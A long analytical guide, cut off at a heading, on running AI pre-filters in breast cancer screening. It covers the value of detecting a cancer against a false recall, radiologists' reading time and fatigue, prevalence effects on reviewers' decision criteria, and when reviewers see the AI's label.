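One way to set the relative value of finding a cancer and avoiding a false recall is to infer it from what radiologists already do. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate that finding a cancer is worth about 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a recall. The invented prices imply a ratio of 200. The estimate assumes that experienced American radiologists strike the best possible balance between missed cancers and false recalls. Fan and colleagues don't apply it to Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women.

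They also examined a Norwegian simulation with 122,969 mammograms. Per 100,000 examinations, raising the share the AI clears from 50 to 70% would avoid about 900 recalls but miss about 50 more cancers, or 18 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. They found that overall utility fell as the AI cleared more, but their measure doesn't count the radiologists' time saved, which is the main reason for using a filter. Bernstein and colleagues object that any such ratio is hard to define and to justify, economically or ethically.

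Health economists instead weigh costs against health gains. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, screening by AI alone missed 59 fewer cancers than double reading (85 versus 144) but cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more, or about 23,000 dollars for each additional cancer found. Whether this is a good price depends on what else the health service could buy with the money.

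*Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* reports on online discussions with 50 women. They were positive about AI but wanted people to remain central to screening. They also expected clear responsibility for decisions, a way to contest them, and equally good performance for everyone screened.

The body responsible for the programme should set the values together with women who attend it, before anyone calculates the threshold those values produce. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the value of catching a cancer until the threshold fits the staff rota. De Vries and colleagues suggest that sites could choose among AI workflows according to their own priorities and capacity. In a national programme, this could make a woman more likely to have a cancer missed than a woman in the next district, only because her clinic has fewer radiologists. If a programme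 allows such differences, it should publish each site's threshold and the yield of the last band that nobody reads.

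## Estimate reviewers' time and fatigue

A filter that removes 60% of the cases removes less than 60% of the work, because it mostly clears the quick ones. Much of a radiologist's screening work also comes after the reading, in meetings and follow-up tests. A planner therefore has to know how long each kind of case takes and how long people can keep judging difficult cases well.

### The quick cases go first

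In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues timed radiologists who used the AI viewer. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds for the few that could set off a late warning.

Staffing depends on total time, so the calculation needs means, which a few slow readings pull well above the medians. The means were 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others. If c is the share of cases that the AI clears, then

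share of reading time saved = c × (mean time for cleared cases) / (mean time for all cases)

The AI tagged 59.4% of these examinations as normal, so the mean reading time for all of them was about 50 seconds. Clearing the tagged ones would save 46% of total reading time. The remaining examinations would take 67 seconds on average, a third more than the mean for the full set.

The saving may be larger when compared with reading without any AI. Radiologists could see the normal tag before they opened an examination, and the viewer let them read tagged examinations consecutively from a list, so they may have hurried. If they would otherwise have spent 50 seconds on each tagged examination, clearing them would save 52%. The 67-second figure is also uncertain, because the study could not time the radiologists who switched software for examinations without the tag. A programme can avoid both problems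 by running the AI in the background with its results hidden, then sorting its radiologists' ordinary reading times by AI score.

Workforce forecasts can overestimate the time saved by treating a cut in cases as an equal cut in reading time. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites studies in which AI identified up to 50% of screening mammograms as almost certainly normal, and assumes that delegating them would cut mammogram reading time by 50%. At the German reading times, clearing half the examinations would save only 37% of reading time.

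Filtering out easy cases also saves less time if AI has already made them faster to review. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) describes eight radiologists in Singapore who reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first without AI and later with software that sorted the list by urgency and drafted the reports. The median time for a normal X-ray fell by 90%, from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For a critical X-ray, it fell by 36%, from 3 minutes to just under 2 minutes.

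Multiplying these medians by the number of X-rays in each category gives a rough estimate that normal X-rays took about 39% of reporting time without AI and about 13% with it. A hospital that already uses such drafts would therefore save little more time by clearing the normal X-rays altogether, and it can't add the two savings together.

Results this large are unusual for AI in imaging. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a systematic review of 48 studies on efficiency. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but meta-analyses of 12 of the studies found no significant effect.

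### Reading is a small part of the job

Norway's 16 breast centres had 70.7 radiologist positions in 2024. Hovda and colleagues calculated how much of that capacity screening uses. They counted one minute per reading, one hour per recall, and five minutes of a consensus meeting for an average of 2.5 radiologists.

| Task | Person-years in 2024 | Share of all radiologist work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | 6.5 | 9% |
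| Consensus meetings | 2.9 | 4% |
| Recalls | 6.3 | 9% |
| All screening work | 15.8 | 22% |

Replacing one of the two readers with AI for every examination would save 3.3 person-years. That is half the reading time but only 4.5% of these radiologists' total working time, since they spend most of it on other patients. The benefit would also vary by centre, because reading takes 5% of radiologists' time at one and 21% at another.

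More recalls could easily cancel the time saved by replacing a reader. Each extra percentage point in the recall rate adds almost two person-years of work, so a rise from 3.2% to about 4.9% would eliminate the saving. At 5.5%, the highest rate that Hovda and colleagues consider, radiologists would have about 1.2 person-years more work than before. A fall to 2.0% would save 2.4 person-years, nearly three-quarters as much as replacing a reader.

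The allowance of a minute per reading is deliberately generous, since the measured mean was 41 seconds. At 41 seconds, replacing a reader saves 2.2 person-years, which a recall rate of about 4.3% would cancel. The researchers excluded readings of more than ten minutes from that mean, assuming that the radiologist had been distracted or had forgotten to log out. Only 0.6% of readings were that long, but including them raises the mean to 48 seconds.

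None of these figures includes the work the AI creates. Hovda and colleagues point out that radiologists also spend time on local validation, pilot testing and quality checks.

### Long lists of normal images

Reading hundreds of normal images is monotonous, and readers' attention may slip. A filter should reduce this kind of fatigue, but it may cause another kind by removing the easy cases that give readers some rest between hard decisions.

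Based on the German reading times, a radiologist without a filter reads about 71 examinations an hour, of which 29 have no normal tag. With the filter, she would read about 54 an hour, none of them with the tag. That is a quarter fewer examinations, but nearly twice as many of the more difficult ones.

There is far more evidence on monotony. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and psychologists have since found this decline, called the "vigilance decrement", in many laboratory tasks. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a large English trial, describes reading screening mammograms as "repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging", so the trial's researchers expected the same decline.

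*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial covering nearly 1.2 million women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms, typically about 35, to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. If attention faded during a batch, opposite orders would ensure that at least one reader was fresh for each woman, and the pair would find more cancers. The detection rate was almost the same in both groups, at 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order.

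A batch of 35 may be too short for fatigue to develop. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 examinations without a break of 20 minutes or more. It counted as misses the cancers that doctors diagnosed up to three years later. Sensitivity did not fall. Readers sped up from 74 seconds per examination at the start to 55 at the 200th, and the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The fall also appeared in batches that readers took in reverse, so easier cases at the end of the list do not explain it.

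*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed Norwegian data on 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, and its results are slightly less reassuring.

| Position since the last break | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 94.8% | 35 seconds |
| 60th | 87.7% | 95.2% | 27 seconds |
| 150th | 85.9% | 95.9% | 23 seconds |

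Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 examinations. They estimate that faster reading explains 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers. Their sensitivity figures omit cancers that both radiologists overlooked. The English analysis is stronger on this point, but its readers took longer over each case, so a programme with faster readers may be more like Norway's.

Both studies suggest that monotony does little harm when experienced people set their own pace. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has decided, unlike a radar signal, which disappears if the operator looks away. A filter would therefore gain little sensitivity by making the work less boring. Shortening a list from 150 examinations to 60 might recover at most the 1.8 percentage points between those positions in the Norwegian table, and only if the harder mix of cases has no effect of its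 own.

### Lists of difficult cases

No published trial appears to have measured fatigue in radiologists who read only the cases an AI found difficult. The closest substitute is research with test sets, which contain a much higher share of abnormal cases than a clinic would see. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six such studies, combining two of them. The share of abnormal cases ranged from 41 to 76%.

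| Cases in one session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |

In another set of 100 chest CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 points, but the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down when they needed to. In that respect, the task was more like watching radar than reading mammograms.

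The two mammography sessions show no clear decline within 50 cases, but only eight people read each set, and a fall of 7 points could be real. Readers also know that a mistake in a test harms nobody. The sets contained a far higher proportion of abnormal cases than a filtered screening list, where prevalence might be 2 or 3%.

Reviewers' fatigue may depend less on the number of cases than on the amount of material in each. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* tested readers on an enriched set of breast MRI scans, each of which contains more images than a mammogram. Overall accuracy tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in a batch. The researchers suggest that the extra images may tire readers sooner.

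Fatigue can also build up over a whole shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked for more than ten hours at a time. Major errors, those that could affect a patient, occurred in 2% of their reports from the last two hours and in 1% of earlier ones. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations found more major errors late in shifts, in longer shifts and on busier days. A filter that shortens the day could therefore reduce fatigue even if each hour becomes harder. If managers fill the time saved with more difficult cases, radiologists will work just as long and each hour will be harder.

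Radiologists have raised this concern. Nash, Vaz and colleagues warn in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) that removing normal X-rays could increase fatigue and the risk of error. Parikh and Lexa expect that reading only highly complex studies all day may cause stress. Both are reasonable predictions from people who know the work, but neither article measures the effect.

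Surveys of burnout don't settle whether AI reduces reviewers' fatigue. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China. After adjusting for differences between the groups, 40.9% of those who regularly used AI had symptoms of burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. The difference was in emotional exhaustion, and the odds of burnout were higher among the most frequent users.

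But the survey took place at a single point in time, and before adjustment the AI users also read more images per day (a median of 131 versus 100). Busy departments may be more likely to buy AI. The survey asked about AI for interpreting images in general, not filters specifically. Parikh and Lexa contrast it with another Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, which found that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. They call the evidence inconclusive, so a planner has no basis for adding a burnout allowance to the staffing figures. A department can survey its own staff before and after it introduces a filter.

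A proper trial would randomly assign reading sessions to lists of only difficult cases or to mixed lists. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, it would need about 900 cancers in each group. A programme like the illustrative one, which escalates 68 cancers per 10,000 women, would have to screen about 265,000 women to find enough cancers for both groups. That is too many for one clinic but feasible for a national programme.

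### Turn the estimates into a staffing plan

The calculation starts with the hours for each kind of work, before and after filtering. The example below is for a programme with 100,000 examinations a year, two readers, 11,000 consensus meetings and 4,000 recalls. It uses the German reading times and the Norwegian allowances for meetings and recalls. The AI clears 60% of examinations, which account for 25% of the meetings and 15% of the recalls, the same shares as in PRAIM's control group. The last column assumes that recalls rise by 15% instead, about as much as in the Spanish AITIC trial.

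| Radiologist hours per year | No filter | Filter, recalls fall 15% | Filter, recalls rise 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cases the AI would clear | 1,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the other cases | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,290 | 1,720 | 1,720 |
| Recalls | 4,000 | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| Total | 9,080 | 6,610 | 7,810 |
| Saving | | 27% | 14% |

A 60% cut in cases therefore reduces reading time by 47% and radiologists' screening work by 14 to 27%. Under the Norwegian assumption that a full-time radiologist works 180 seven-hour days a year, the programme would need 5.2 to 6.2 full-time radiologists instead of 7.2. It should not cut any posts until it knows whether its own recalls rise or fall.

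Productivity targets have to change at the same time. A radiologist who used to read 71 examinations an hour would need 80 minutes for 71 escalated ones. Radiologists' pay in the United States often depends on a measure of output that, as Parikh and Lexa note, does not adjust for case complexity. These radiologists could therefore lose income when AI filters out the quick cases.

It is better to set session length in minutes than in cases. At the German average, a batch of 65 ordinary examinations takes about 55 minutes and contains 26 without a normal tag. After filtering, a radiologist would read 49 examinations in the same 55 minutes, all without the tag. To keep to 26 of these harder cases, the radiologist would have to stop after about half an hour. Nobody has tested which limit is right. A cautious programme could plan sessions of 30 to 55 minutes and let radiologists stop earlier if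 they feel tired.

Frequent compulsory breaks, however, would keep readers in the early part of a session, when they raise more false alarms. Among the English readers, only about half of the fall in recalls came within the first 40 examinations after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length readers choose themselves. Their readers had ordinary lists, so the advice may not hold for filtered ones, but it is a good reason not to impose a break every 20 minutes as a precaution. Most breast radiologists also have other work, so a clinic can schedule reading between other tasks instead of leaving gaps in the day.

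Nash and colleagues also suggest mixing normal cases back into the list. If the programme in the example returned 10,000 of its 60,000 cleared examinations to the radiologists, one case in five would be easy, and the average reading would take 61 seconds instead of 67. With two readers, the extra readings would take about 220 hours a year, or 9% of the hours saved in the more favourable scenario. Whether this would make the work less tiring is unknown, but radiologists would also get practice with normal images and catch some of the AI's misses, which makes the extra time easier to justify.

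Within a few weeks of starting to use the filter, the programme can replace the borrowed reading times with its own. It should record each radiologist's reading times and recalls by position in the session. The English readers read faster and recalled fewer cases towards the end of a session without missing more cancers, so these changes alone are not signs of fatigue. A more useful check is to have colleagues reread random samples of early and late cases that the first reader judged normal, without knowing when in the session each came up, and to compare the results.

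## Allow for changes in how reviewers judge an enriched caseload

Radiologists who see positives more often may flag doubtful cases more readily or less readily than before. Either change alters how many cancers the programme finds and how many healthy women it recalls. The staffing plan does not allow for this, because it assumes that radiologists judge each image as they did before the filter.

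### Separation and criterion

Signal detection theory divides a reviewer's performance into two parts: how well she separates positives from negatives, and where she puts her decision criterion. In its simplest form, every case gives her some amount of evidence. The amounts for negatives and positives follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and she flags each case whose evidence lies above a fixed point. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

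d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling positive cases from negative ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards calling cases negative.

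In the Norwegian data, radiologists caught 667 of the 798 cancers with scores of 8 to 10 (84%), and they falsely recalled 5.4% of the healthy women in that range. That gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 0.3. If they recalled women on less evidence, c would fall while d′ stayed the same.

The best criterion depends on prevalence. A reviewer should flag a case if the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a positive than from a negative. The ratio of those two likelihoods has to exceed

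best cut-off = (negatives / positives) × (cost of a false alarm / value of a catch)

At the invented prices, a catch is worth 200 false alarms, so the best cut-off is 142/200, or 0.71, before filtering and 43/200, or 0.22, afterwards. Changing the prices would scale both cut-offs equally, so the cut-off would still fall by a factor of 3.3. A radiologist who flags more readily after the filter arrives may therefore be adapting correctly rather than showing a bias.

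The full factor of 3.3 applies only if the AI's score adds evidence independent of the radiologist's own. An AI clears images because they look normal. If the radiologist can already see everything the score is based on, the AI's decision to escalate an image gives her no new information, and she should judge the image exactly as before. Radiologists and the AI react to many of the same features, so the right adjustment is probably somewhere between none and 3.3.

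### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect: people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that lowering prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30 and 40%.

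Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between low prevalence and prevalence of about 50%. At low prevalence, people required much more evidence before calling something a target (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to separate targets from other items did not change reliably (0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but there is little doubt about the direction. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

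*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best clinical test. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, at 50% prevalence.

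The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. These rates imply that c fell from about 0.2 to −0.3 and d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, so the radiologists may have searched more thoroughly as well as flagging more readily.

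Apart from prevalence, the session also differed from the clinic because the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would work against their result. But people taking a test also work without interruptions and are more inclined to look for abnormalities.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If lapses of attention cause most misses, an enriched list could help radiologists find more cancers without extra false alarms. The meta-analysis gives little support for a gain that large, because better attention should also have raised d′.

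### A list in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested enrichment and AI support together on 758 Swedish screening mammograms from 2010 to 2013. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists carried out full double reading with consensus meetings, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. They were not told what proportion of the women had cancer. The table compares their decisions with the original screening radiologists' decisions for the same women. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

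| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Enriched list, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Enriched list, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously began to flag more readily. This fits the fall in c but not the fall in d′, which means the readers were also worse at telling the two groups apart. If only the criterion had moved, specificity would have been about 94% at a sensitivity of 81%, but it was 67%.

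Missing information probably explains much of that. The original radiologists could see earlier images, biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported, while the study's readers had only the current mammogram. The study also had only three readers, none of whom were the original radiologists and two of whom were its authors. The healthy women were selected at random, so the list lacked the harder negatives that an AI filter would leave. The study is good evidence that radiologists' behaviour can change a great deal, but it cannot show how much of the change prevalence caused.

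In the second round, the radiologists saw a score for each examination and marks on suspicious areas. The software, Lunit's Insight MMG, had a threshold set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On its own, it flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

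Nearly all the changes were from positive to negative. Two radiologists shared the role of first reader, and they reversed 66 of 321 positive assessments and only 2 of 437 negative ones. The second reader reversed 102 of 251 positive assessments and 4 of 507 negative ones. Between 31 and 38% of the women whose positive assessments the readers reversed had cancer. Readers seldom withdrew findings they had rated as probably or definitely malignant, but often withdrew doubtful ones.

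The AI thus moved the readers' criterion back towards that of ordinary screening and also helped them tell positive cases from negative ones more accurately. Because the AI round always came second, practice may account for part of the improvement.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on prevalence. In the study, readers avoided about three false recalls for each additional cancer they missed. At the same rates, readers of the illustrative programme's 3,000 escalated examinations would miss about 4 more cancers and avoid about 550 false recalls, or more than 130 for each cancer. The trade would still be a slight loss under the invented weighting, which counts one caught cancer as worth 200 false alarms.

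### Volunteers who gave balanced answers to an unbalanced list

The user study by Pesenti and colleagues found the reverse of the prevalence effect. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 226. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, all drawn from those that a learning-to-defer system had passed to humans. One group saw a 50/50 mix, while for the others 90% of the galaxies belonged to one class, smooth or non-smooth. Nobody told the participants the mix or whether their answers were right.

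The table shows how often they classified each kind of galaxy correctly. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| | When 90% of the list | When 50% of the list | When 10% of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Non-smooth galaxies | about 65% | about 78% | 86% |

People did worst on whichever class was most common. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, they were right about 65% of the time, although answering "smooth" every time would have scored 90%. Only about 57% of their answers were "smooth" (a calculated figure). They could tell the classes apart about as well as the balanced group could, but their criterion had shifted away from "smooth", which was the wrong direction.

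Pesenti and colleagues attribute this to the "test-taker's effect". Students who have answered "A" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test begin to doubt themselves, because they expect the answers to be mixed. The galaxy volunteers had seen six examples of each class beforehand, which may have suggested an even split. In both unbalanced groups, volunteers were more likely to be wrong when they gave a different answer after a long run of identical ones.

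The near-even split of the answers supports the explanation better than that last pattern does. Someone with no expectations would also produce the pattern, because long runs in an unbalanced list consist mostly of the common answer, so a switch after one usually goes to the rare class and is usually wrong. Accuracy did not change over the 150 images, which makes fatigue or early confusion unlikely.

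### Why the findings point in different directions

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, also found that people's judgments can shift in the opposite direction from a change in prevalence. Students judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, they began to call purplish dots blue. Participants' ideas of a threatening face and an unethical research proposal also widened when these became rare.

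One of the seven studies raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, much as a pre-filter raises prevalence. In this small study of 22 students, those who saw the rise then called fewer in-between dots blue, while those whose share stayed at 50% did not change how they judged. A radiologist who reacted like this would require more evidence after filtering and miss more cancers. The opposite could happen where the AI also settles the obvious positives. For example, moderators who no longer see flagrant posts might start to remove milder ones.

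Feedback explains part of the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with the share of blue dots falling from 50% to 10%. Participants who were told after each dot whether they were right became stricter about calling dots blue, while those who weren't told became looser. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they answer "yes" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more careful.

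| Study | Task | Prevalences compared | Feedback on each case | At the higher prevalence, people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists, mammograms | 1% and 50% | No | More readily |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Radiologists, mammograms | Ordinary screening and 50% | None reported | More readily |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Volunteers, galaxies | 10%, 50% and 90% | No | Less readily |
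| Levari and colleagues | Students, dots | 6% and 50% | No | Less readily |
| Lyu and colleagues (2021) | Volunteers, dots | 10% and 50% | Yes | More readily |
| | | | No | Less readily |
| Lyu and colleagues (2025) | Laboratory professionals, blood cells | 20% and 50% | Yes | More readily |
| | | | No | No clear change |

Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the mammography studies had none and still flagged more readily. They knew from years of experience how rare cancer normally is and could recognise many of the cancers with confidence, so they could tell from a list full of obvious tumours that prevalence was high. The galaxy volunteers had no such knowledge, and the images were hard enough that even the balanced group was right only 75% of the time, so they could not easily work out the mix from what they saw.

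The blood-cell study most closely resembles switching on a filter. Twelve of its professionals first judged cells with feedback while prevalence fell to 20%. Prevalence then returned to 50% and the feedback stopped, both unannounced. The professionals kept their strict criterion for all of the next 120 cells. Experts may therefore keep judging a richer caseload by the standards they used for the old one, at least for a while.

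### How large a shift to plan for

All these experiments used far higher prevalences than a screening filter produces. In the illustrative programme, prevalence rises from 0.7% to 2.3%. At the German reading speeds, a radiologist would come across a cancer about every 50 minutes instead of every two hours, and she might not notice the change for days.

The results can be scaled down because, in the theory, the best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the step from 0.7% to 2.3% is about a quarter of the step from 0.7% to 50%. The table therefore applies a quarter of the shifts in c from the two mammography studies to the Norwegian radiologists' performance on escalated cases. The last row applies the whole factor of 3.3.

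| Change in criterion | Cancers found, of 68 | False recalls, of 2,932 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 158 |
| A quarter of the shift in Evans and colleagues | 59 | about 200 |
| A quarter of the shift in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 61 | about 270 |
| Full adjustment for prevalence | 63 | about 370 |

Without a filter, the programme would have about 258 false recalls, so a shift like the one in the third row would cancel the entire reduction expected from the filter. A lower criterion may also partly explain why both recalls and detection rose in AITIC, the Spanish trial.

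These scenarios are not forecasts. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. At that rate, a rise of 1.6 points would have almost no effect. But few of their studies tested prevalences below 1%, and they compared every low prevalence with one near 50%, so the linear estimate is unreliable for small differences between low prevalences.

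Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), analyzed data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. They found that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency, which would make a threefold rise matter more. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

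The frequency of each kind of item mattered in the game. A type that makes up a tenth of cancers would rise from 0.07% to 0.23% of a radiologist's cases after filtering, which is still very rare. The comparison is loose because different cancers look more alike than different weapons do, but an enriched caseload may do little to help radiologists detect unusual tumours.

### Keep the criterion where the programme wants it

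A programme should first decide how readily it wants radiologists to recall women from the filtered list. It can then use several methods to bring radiologists to that threshold.

The easiest step is to tell reviewers the mix: about 1 in 44 of these women has cancer, compared with 1 in 143 before. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that escalated cases may be unbalanced, but did not test this. A general warning may not be enough. Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and in another study offered money for consistent answers, but participants still widened their concept of blue.

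Giving reviewers prevalence figures may work better. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier blood-cell study in which telling people the prevalence before each block changed their criterion without any feedback. They also cite an experiment that gave three groups of radiologists different prevalence figures for the same chest X-rays. Specificity fell when the stated prevalence was higher, but sensitivity did not change significantly. A programme that announces a higher cancer rate could therefore get more false recalls without a gain in sensitivity, so it should also state the recall rate it expects.

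Feedback has a stronger effect, but the wrong kind could make matters worse. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every case made people even less willing to call a case positive at low prevalence, probably because it kept confirming that "negative" was right. Screening radiologists learn within weeks that a woman they recalled was healthy, while a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A fair summary would show false recalls and interval cancers together. It is unknown whether periodic summaries shift reviewers' criterion, since the meta-analysis found only one publication that tested them, and it showed no clear effect.

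Some researchers have told people that they missed more than they really had, to make them more willing to flag. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which this made participants flag too readily. Misleading staff is also an ethical problem, and Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that people stop responding to information they know to be unreliable.

Because seeded cases are old examinations with known outcomes, radiologists can get immediate feedback on misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Only one raised detection, by placing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare ones, and it also raised false alarms. Showing radiologists a burst of cancers before a session is therefore a way to lower their criterion for reporting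 cancer, and makes sense only if that criterion has become too strict.

Evans and colleagues propose using seeded cases for audit as well. Their system revealed that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, and it kept the case out of the official records. Each of the 14 radiologists saw only about eight cases, far too few to judge an individual. Estimating one person's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 cancers. Adding 60 to a list of 3,000 would nearly double the prevalence of cancer and so change the behaviour being measured. A programme should therefore spread them over a year or more.

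A programme can track recalls by AI score without any extra cases. Before launch, it calculates its radiologists' past recall and detection rates for each score that it will escalate, then compares them with the rates for the same scores after launch. If both rates rise, radiologists are probably recalling women more readily. If recalls rise and detection does not, radiologists may have become worse at telling which women have cancer, or the extra recalls may come from women with little chance of cancer. If both rates fall, radiologists have become stricter.

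A shift in how reviewers judge examinations would show up quickly in false recalls. The programme expects 158 false recalls among 3,000 escalated examinations, and chance alone would seldom produce more than about 185, so a rise to 270 would be obvious after one such batch. Confirming a 10% rise in cancer detection would take far longer, because it would require about 800 detected cancers, from well over 100,000 women screened. In the meantime, the programme has to decide whether to tolerate the extra recalls without knowing whether they help find more cancers.

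Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recommend monitoring each radiologist as well as the whole group. An average can hide one radiologist who has become stricter and another who recalls twice as many women as before. Radiologists who also read unfiltered lists need separate figures for each kind of list, because a criterion learned on one list can carry over to the next. In Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin lesions cited by Lyu and colleagues (2025), people who had just had feedback on a high-prevalence block flagged lesions more readily in the next block. A clinic could reduce this carryover by giving each radiologist only one kind of list per day.

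## Decide when reviewers see the AI's label

Reviewers who see the AI's label before judging a case tend to move towards it, even when it is wrong, an effect called anchoring. The label can be a score, a category, a mark on an image or anything else that reveals the AI's assessment. Hiding it prevents anchoring but also discards information that could, for example, reveal a missed cancer. A reasonable default for a pre-filter is to record the reviewer's own judgement first, then show the label where the two disagree.

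### What escalation already reveals

When an AI clears the low-risk cases, reviewers know that it did not clear any of the cases they see. In the illustrative programme, 2.3% of the women whose images reach the radiologist have cancer, compared with 0.7% before filtering. The programme can hide which cases the AI escalated only by mixing some cleared ones back in. With one cleared examination for every four escalated ones, cancer prevalence on the radiologist's list would still be about 1.8%.

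The meaning of an escalation depends on the AI's rule for escalating cases. The Dutch system of Verboom and colleagues escalates examinations the AI is uncertain about. These contained slightly less cancer than the rest, so a radiologist there would be wrong to read "escalated" as "suspicious". Reviewers therefore need to know the rule as well as the prevalence.

An AI score gives reviewers far more information than the fact that an examination was flagged. In the Norwegian data of Bergan and colleagues, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 17 examinations with a score of 10, but in only about 1 in 370 with a score of 8 or 9. A filter that clears scores of 1 to 7 puts both groups on the same list.

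| What the reviewer sees | What it gains | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| No label | An independent judgement | Missing what only the AI noticed |
| Only that the AI escalated the case | A reason to look carefully | Reading too much into the escalation |
| Score or marking before judging | Help with easily overlooked findings | Following the AI when it is wrong |
| Label after a first judgement | An independent judgement and a chance to correct it | Defending the first judgement when the AI is right |

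### Telling people only that the AI escalated a case

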